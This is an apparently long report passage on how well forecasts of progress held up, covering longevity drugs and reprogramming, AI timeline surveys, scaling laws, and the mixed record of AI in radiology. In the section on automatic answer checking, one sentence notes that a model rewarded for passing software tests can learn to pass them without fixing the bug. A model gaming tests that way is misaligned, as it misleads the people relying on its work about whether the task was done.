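Eroom's law counts new drugs rather than the years of life they add, and one very good drug may add more than fifty mediocre ones. The decline also stopped around 2010, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases and choose targets supported by genetic evidence. But while Kurzweil was forming his forecast, companies were getting fewer new drugs for each dollar they spent on development. He extrapolated an acceleration from the trend in research tools and assumed that the results would follow the same trend.

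### Rapamycin and cell reprogramming

Rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients rejecting transplanted organs, is the best-supported life-extending drug in mice. In 2009 three American laboratories reported feeding it to mice from the age of 600 days, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. The age by which 90% of the animals had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. Higher doses later extended median lifespan by about a quarter. In 2025 another group combined rapamycin with a cancer drug, trametinib, and extended median lifespan by about 30%.

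Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that such drugs work better than treating diseases one by one because they postpone many at once. In humans, however, researchers have mostly studied safety and short-term effects. A trial published in 2025 gave 114 healthy adults low weekly doses or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug seemed safe, and women on the higher dose gained some muscle, but it did not reduce deep belly fat, the main outcome. The trial was much too short to measure survival.

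A drug's likely benefit to people depends on how results in mice translate. A drug that adds 15% to a mouse's life gives it about four and a half more months. The same percentage would give a person 12 years. But if de Grey is right that drugs that imitate hunger give long-lived species only about as much extra time as short-lived ones, a person might gain little more than the mouse. Nobody has followed treated people long enough to know. Either result would fall far short of escape velocity, which requires gains that continue year after year.

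Partial cell reprogramming is closer to the rejuvenation that de Grey had in mind. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found four genes that can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers now try to switch on some of these genes briefly, so that an old cell regains youthful activity but remains the same type of cell. Cells reprogrammed too far can form tumours.

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, mentions that reprogramming has extended the remaining lifespan of aged animals. In the best-known experiment, very old mice lived about twice as long after treatment as untreated ones. The untreated mice had only about nine weeks left, so the gain was roughly ten weeks, far less than the extra two years de Grey's target would require.

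In January 2026 American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming. Its treatment uses a virus to carry three of Yamanaka's genes into the eye, and patients switch the genes on by taking an antibiotic. The trial is for people with glaucoma or another disease that damages the optic nerve. The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can treat one small area and measure vision within months. Success would show that reprogramming can be safe and perhaps useful in one tissue, but not whether it lengthens life.

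### Whether AI has made trials faster

AI has so far saved time mainly before human trials begin. Insilico Medicine used it to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to go from the target to a molecule ready for final laboratory tests, a stage that usually takes several years. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But human testing still took more than three years, from the first doses through recruitment, treatment and analysis to the release of results in June 2025. The drug has yet to be shown to work in a larger and longer trial.

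AI may also make trials more likely to succeed. A 2024 review found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of human testing, which mainly checks safety, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. In the second phase, which checks whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the usual rate. Only about ten molecules had reached that stage, so the 40% figure could change considerably.

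Suppose a drug normally needs five years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. If AI cut the laboratory work to one year, the total would fall from 13 years to nine. If AI also chose better molecules, companies would waste less money on failures, which would weaken Eroom's law. But each successful trial would still have to last long enough to show a difference, which for ageing is a very long time. If researchers began a 20-year trial of a perfect drug in 2027, they would not have the full results until 2047, 11 years after the date to which de Grey gave even odds.

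## Machine learning: early arrivals in mathematics and language, late ones in robotics

Unlike ageing researchers, machine-learning researchers can often test a new idea in a day. But fast experiments gave them no practice at predicting when machines would match people, because no such prediction had ever come true.

### Dates for human-level AI before 2016

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 from experts, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 from journalists and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the data didn't support the popular theory that forecasters choose a date just before their own death, in time for AI to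 save them.

Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped people predict human-level AI. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. A habitual guess of "in 20 years" was badly wrong in 1970 but may turn out to be nearly right for someone who made it in 2008. Their better argument was that experts develop good judgment by making similar judgments repeatedly and quickly learning the results, which nobody could do with human-level AI. They also distinguished progress that needs only work and money, which managers can roughly schedule, from progress that needs a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody can schedule.

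*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of 549 people replied. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. They also chose the research approaches they thought most likely to contribute to such a machine. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), which together produced today's language models, ranked lower.

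In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He started from the speed of supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The first supercomputer officially passed that speed in 2022, so his hardware forecast was far closer than Kurzweil's. He thought the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms, and guessed that neural networks and related methods would supply a crucial part within ten years.

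A commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that other people with similar knowledge disagreed, so Legg needed a good reason to be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and machine learning, and that those he had asked mostly shared his view, though he admitted the selection was probably biased. The window has not yet ended. Language models now outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, but machines can't do most manual jobs. Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did. This makes the forecast hard to score, because sceptics would deny it whether or not it had arrived.

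### What researchers expected in 2016

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They showed each milestone to a random subset of respondents, so only 30 to 45 people answered each of the questions about laundry, essays and mathematics. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

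| Task in the 2016 survey | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Late |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Open; some driverless freight runs in Texas since 2025 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | Early 2026 | About three years early |
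| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students | Early 2050 | About 24 years early |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including choosing the theorems | Late 2059 | Partly met, about 33 years early |

Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations since at least 2010, when one at Berkeley took more than 20 minutes to fold a towel. Newer robots are much faster, but none seems to have matched a store employee at folding a mixed pile of clothes in a published demonstration. The definition of "feasible" leaves room for argument, since a laboratory might be able to build a robot that does so within a year if it tried hard enough.

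The prediction for truck driving may turn out to be about right, but highway driving is only part of the job. Drivers also have to back into crowded loading docks and deal with loose cargo.

GPT-4, released in 2023, reached the essay milestone early. It could write a good school essay on almost any historical subject, and because the text was newly written, it contained few of the copied passages that plagiarism detectors look for.

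In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers. The best human score was 90. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later, but it counts only partly towards the theorem milestone because people had posed the question.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field again in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Respondents expected several near-term milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, but their forecast for human-level machine intelligence was almost the same, with a 50% chance by 2060.

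### Moravec's paradox

The respondents had ranked these tasks roughly by how hard people find them. Far more people can learn to fold shirts for a shop than can win the Putnam competition. The respondents also expected machines to be able to do a surgeon's job in 31 to 46 years, and an AI researcher's in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned against this kind of ranking in 1988. He observed that computers could play checkers as well as adults but couldn't see and move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and the reverse. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much calculation is involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good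 at it. It feels difficult because they have to do it consciously.

Someone who applied Moravec's paradox in 2016 would have moved their forecast for robots doing laundry later and their forecast for machines proving theorems earlier, and both changes would have been correct. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, applies the paradox this way in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He explains that great mathematical problems look extremely hard to him, but that this may not reflect how hard they are for a machine.

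Moravec's paradox fits other tasks less well. People find it easy to recognise a cat, follow speech in a noisy room or chat about their weekend, and machines could do all of these before they could prove important theorems. The paradox also predicts only the order in which machines will master tasks, not when. It was as true in 1995 as in 2025, so it can't explain why mathematics advanced so suddenly.

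The supply of training examples explains more of the order in which these abilities arrived. The internet contains trillions of words and billions of labelled pictures, which people had produced for other reasons. Nobody had kept a similar record of how hard people press on a sleeve while folding it. A robotics company has to collect this data itself, often by paying people to guide a robot's arms through the task repeatedly.

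### How the forecasts scored

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in early 2023. The respondents' probabilities implied that about nine would be feasible by then, and Levermore counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.19. Lengthening or shortening every forecast timeline by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27, so the respondents judged the overall pace well.

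They were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. Levermore found that writing and coding had advanced faster than expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. Games may have lagged because several of the milestones limited how much a machine could practise, for example by allowing it only as many games of Go as a human champion plays. Levermore decided many cases by judgment and thought the true count could be anywhere from seven to 15.

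Shorter-term forecasts about mathematics were much too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems. One was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025, but it was already 50.3% in June 2022.

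Google published that result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the 2022 forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing affects how that forecast is scored, but the longer-range forecast was still wrong, because a score the forecasters had expected in 2025 arrived three years early.

The forecasters also had little reason to work hard, since prizes averaged about $80 per person per benchmark, and the contest's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50% even by 2026.

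Forecasters did better after the surprise. The best MATH score reached 69.6% in June 2023, slightly below the median forecast Steinhardt had published a year earlier. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked his own forecasts about equal to those of the forecasting site Metaculus, followed by those of other AI experts and then superforecasters. He had expected the experts to do worse, based on casual conversations, and thought they took more care when they had to write down numbers.

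The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a similar ranking. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
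|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so the forecasting errors are closer to one error than to four separate ones. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that next year will resemble this year, but that assumption failed here. Across all 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts, and a simple extrapolation of trends was more accurate than the typical member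 of either group.

Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Their forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Forecasts for 2025 and their overestimates

The newest results are much better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

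| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
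| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress on software repairs and the growth of public concern, but underestimated revenue by almost half. They did not exaggerate AI progress generally, even though most were early in their careers and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected human-level machines later were about equally accurate.

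They also had an easier task than the 2016 respondents, because they were forecasting only one year ahead and some had already seen OpenAI's o3 model raise the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Good forecasts of this kind show that people can extend a recent trend, but that ability is less useful for forecasting 2050.

### Who expected the Riemann hypothesis to fall

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in December 2059. A separate group of 61 expected some Millennium problem to be solved by September 2031.

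In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Sceptics argued that Millennium problems need new concepts, unlike Olympiad problems, which can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Several thought that language models could never produce such concepts. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

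Optimists often relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year and a half. Claude's proof came about four months after that period ended, from a different company and on a different problem from the one Hassabis apparently meant. The result was hard to predict even in 2026. Earlier that year, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described an advance by Claude on the distribution of prime numbers but said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

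In LEAP's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will therefore resolve as "no", even though AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, about twice the median. His 2027 forecast will get an excellent Brier score because of the waiting period, regardless of AI's progress in mathematics.

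### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured relation by which a model's error falls predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Engineers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the error measures how badly they do it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to hundreds of models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

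L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much.

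| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computing power | Predicted error | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 14.8% |

The last column is e^(−L). Each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the part of the error above 1.69, from 0.89 to 0.44 and then to 0.22.

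Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured them in detail for language models in January 2020. OpenAI acted on these results and that year released GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued soon afterwards that larger models would keep gaining new abilities and that most of the field was ignoring the evidence.

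The researchers who answered the 2016 survey had no such curves to extend. Forecasters had them by 2021, but they would also have had to assume that companies would pay for each hundredfold increase. The price of training rose from millions of dollars to billions, and few investors would have approved that based on a graph alone. People who had watched AI researchers overpromise since the 1950s also had good reason to distrust the curves.

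### From predicting text to solving problems

Scaling laws predict error on text but not which skills will appear when, so even a forecaster who trusted the curves could not have used them to predict the MATH score. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% 36%, and at 99% 82%. A forecaster who had seen only the 1% score would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

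Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that graders who gave partial credit would see steady progress. This is true of the example, but the forecaster would still need to know how accuracy on each step depends on the error in predicting text, which the formula doesn't include. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's text error from smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the score on some programming problems, but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict.

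A forecast that extended the wrong trend could be worse than one that used no trend at all. When Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if existing trends continued. Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion (about 5 × 10¹¹). Google started with a very large language model, trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The earlier trend covered only the increase in model size.

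Forecasters had a simpler reason to make their ranges wide. Scores on a new benchmark often start near zero and rise quickly once people begin working on it. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

### Automatic checking of answers

A model trained on text learns to imitate what people have written, including their mistakes. To go further, it needs practice and feedback on which attempts succeeded. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often provide that feedback by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one, running new code against a set of tests, or checking a proof written in Lean, a language in which every logical step is explicit.

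Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it will succeed about five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The checker picks out the successful attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model may solve in one attempt what used to take hundreds. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read all 500 solutions, most of them wrong in ways that are tedious to find.

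The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because it can't learn anything from 500 failures. Scaling and checking worked so well together because larger models trained on more text began to solve hard problems occasionally, and practice then made them succeed more reliably.

Checking also helps people trust the finished result. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read, and they certified it within a day. People still had to confirm that the statement at the top was the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long.

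Some of LEAP's optimists gave this reason in 2025, noting that mathematics is verifiable. A sceptic on the panel replied that training a model to surpass experts might differ from training it to match them, because somebody has to supply suitable problems and a way to reward success. For proofs, rewarding success turned out to be the easy part, because a proof checker works just as well on a theorem no human has proved.

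Software tests are less dependable than proof checkers. A programmer may write tests that miss an important case, and a model rewarded for passing them can learn to pass without fixing the bug. Lean can verify a theorem but cannot measure whether it is interesting enough for a top journal, which is one reason the 2016 theorem milestone is still open to dispute.

Human experts have lost their lead over AI on many tests that use only text, take little time and are easy to grade. Greg Burnham wrote in a May 2026 newsletter, listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that a new reasoning benchmark cannot have all three of these features and still be one on which experts beat AI.

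Folding a shirt takes little time, but it isn't a text task and is hard to grade automatically. Even at two minutes a shirt, 500 attempts would take one robot almost 17 hours, and a person would have to crumple the shirt after each attempt and judge whether the fold was good enough to sell. Engineers can speed up practice with a simulator, and robots have learned to walk that way. Cloth is much harder to simulate because it bends and slips in ways that depend on the fabric. A robot that folds perfectly in a simulator may still drop a real shirt.

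## Radiology: the software improved and the jobs remained

Software that reads medical scans doesn't have to handle physical objects, as a robot folding shirts does. Hospitals had also stored millions of digital scans along with doctors' reports, which engineers could use as training data. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, therefore seemed likely to be among the first workers that machine learning would replace.

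### What Hinton predicted

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the best-known version of this forecast at a conference in 2016. According to Data Skeptic, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them in five years, then added that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

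Gans separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. The forecast was about what software would be able to do, which was Hinton's field. The advice also depended on how hospitals would use the software and how much other work radiologists had, and Hinton knew much less about those questions.

Hinton has since revised the claim more than once. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) quotes a New York Times article in which he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it a bad prediction. He said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and became a radiologist who only interpreted scans.

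He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he estimates his five-year deadline was too short by about a factor of three, which would move it to about 2031.

In the 2026 interview, Hinton remembered predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years. That is a forecast about deployment, and it is a much stronger claim than his 2016 prediction that software would read scans better than radiologists.

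### What the software can do

The 2016 forecast came true for one disease, pneumonia, in 2017. In Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa describes CheXNet, a model released that year and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and took less than a second per scan.

Hundreds of commercial products followed. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 60 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2016, and 1,614 on the list it published in September 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,164 radiology devices by the end of March.

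FDA clearance is only modest evidence that a product helps patients. About 97% of the devices reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 devices for their effect on patients' health.

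General AI models, which can discuss any image a user uploads, started well behind radiologists. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, higher than the trainees. Companies have released much stronger models since, so radiologists may no longer have the same lead.

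### Lower accuracy in other hospitals

Mousa reports that a product's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Hospitals use different scanners and record cases differently, and a model can come to depend on those details. Yet among products cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

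Developers also tend to train and test models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. Real scans may be blurry, show a mild case, or contain something unexpected. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image.

Doctors can also rely too much on software. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with an early program for detecting cancer found barely half of the cancers. A group that read the same films without it found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the program had missed, apparently because the doctors took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

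American clinics adopted such programs anyway. In 2001, Medicare, the government insurer for older people, began paying about $7 extra per mammogram for their use. By 2010, clinics were using them on about 74% of mammograms. In a study covering 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

### The Swedish mammography trial

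Newer software has done much better in a large trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a trial in which researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI scored each mammogram for risk and sent it to one or two radiologists. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

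The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear mammogram. The table gives rates from HealthDay (2026) and epocrates. It also includes an earlier result, reported in ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), that radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
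|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | About 6.4 | About 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | About 80% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI support was no worse, and they did. The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is more convincing, because radiologists with AI found more cancers without more false alarms. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and these results don't include deaths from breast cancer.

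AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, so the average fell from 2 readings to 1.12, and roughly one mammogram in eight still went to two radiologists. Countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, such as the United States, couldn't save work this way.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can replace a second reader in breast screening, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so it doesn't show that AI can replace the first reader too.

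### More radiologists and higher pay

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Fortune in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system that has built its own AI tools, employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

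In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest on record. Mousa puts radiologists' average pay that year at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after inflation. Fortune puts it at $571,000.

Many radiologists still make little use of AI. Issue Number One (2026) reports that around 30% of American radiologists used it in their routine work in 2025. Surveys that count any use at all give figures closer to half.

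### Automating a task without replacing the job

Hinton's forecast was about one task, but a job usually combines several. Radiologists observed in three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors, taught trainees and performed procedures. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that people predicting the profession's end "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

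The 36% figure probably understates how much of a typical radiologist's work is reading. A commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that the total includes meals, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't do. But even at 36%, if software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need only 64 radiologists for every 100 they have now. The other tasks alone therefore can't explain why employment grew. Software must also have taken over much less of the reading than Hinton expected.

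One reason is that most products look for a single condition in a single type of scan. Even if a program found lung nodules on chest scans perfectly, the radiologist would still have to check the heart, ribs and everything else in the picture, and would probably look at the lungs too. About 60% of products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but they cover only a minority of American scans.

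A narrow tool saves more time when it replaces a slow, separate task. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

### Why a doctor still signs the report

The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Makers of autonomous products have to show, among other things, that the program will reject scans it can't read reliably. One product that passed, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it must refer patients with poor-quality photographs to a specialist.

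A hospital that uses autonomous software also needs someone to pay for the software's mistakes. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. The maker of IDx-DR promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they follow the instructions. Few companies could afford to make that promise for every disease a chest scan might reveal.

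Payment rules give hospitals little reason to push for change. By mid-2024 Medicare had set payments for only about ten AI devices, so most hospitals that bought one had to recover the cost through faster work. That is hard if a radiologist must review the whole scan before signing the report.

Some obstacles are getting smaller. The FDA now lets companies get certain model updates approved in advance, although Mousa wrote in 2025 that they needed new approval whenever they retrained a model. About 10% of the AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025 had an approved plan for updates.

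### Faster reading and more scans

If radiologists can read scans faster, doctors may order more of them. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 scans a week and each takes ten minutes to read. AI then cuts reading time by 30%, and the number of scans rises by 40%:

Before: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 minutes

After: 1,400 × 7 = 9,800 minutes

Total reading time falls by only 2%. The hospital may even need more radiologists, because extra scans also create work outside reading. If reading takes up 36% of radiologists' time and half of their other work grows with the number of scans, their total workload rises by about 12%.

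Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Across the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Emergency departments got X-ray reports in about half the time, and doctors began ordering scans they would once have considered too slow.

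Hinton now gives this as his first explanation for the failed forecast, but it probably accounts for little of the growth so far. AI can't have made reading scans much cheaper if most radiologists weren't using it routinely. An ageing population needs more scans anyway, and emergency doctors order them to save time or protect themselves from lawsuits.

Rising demand also can't protect radiologists' jobs indefinitely. If AI cut reading time by 90%, scans would have to rise tenfold to keep total reading time the same, and hospitals couldn't expand that quickly. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is already short 600 imaging technologists, the people who operate the scanners.

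### Whether Hinton was only early

Hinton's defenders can point to products that do more than look for one condition. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth program that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). It uses a foundation model, a large model that engineers can adapt to many tasks. Another company, Aidoc, has a program that drafts chest X-ray reports. The FDA gave the program "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't allow the company to sell it (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)).

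Some hospital managers think the software is ready now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim from another hospital executive, David Lubarsky, that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially normal scans from low-risk patients. That figure doesn't measure how often AI would call an abnormal scan normal, which is the more dangerous mistake.

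The defence works better for Hinton's forecast than for his advice. Software already outperforms radiologists at some kinds of reading and may soon do so at most. But if training programmes had stopped taking students in 2016, they would have turned away roughly 10,000 future radiologists by now, during a shortage. Hospitals would have needed many of those doctors even if AI takes over nearly all reading in 2031.

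Good evidence that Hinton was merely early would be a trial in many hospitals in which software read complete scans alone, including scans showing rare conditions, and missed no more serious disease than radiologists did. Another thousand product clearances wouldn't show that. The trial would need about 30,000 scans without a serious miss to show with 95% confidence that software misses something serious in fewer than one scan in 10,000, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars.

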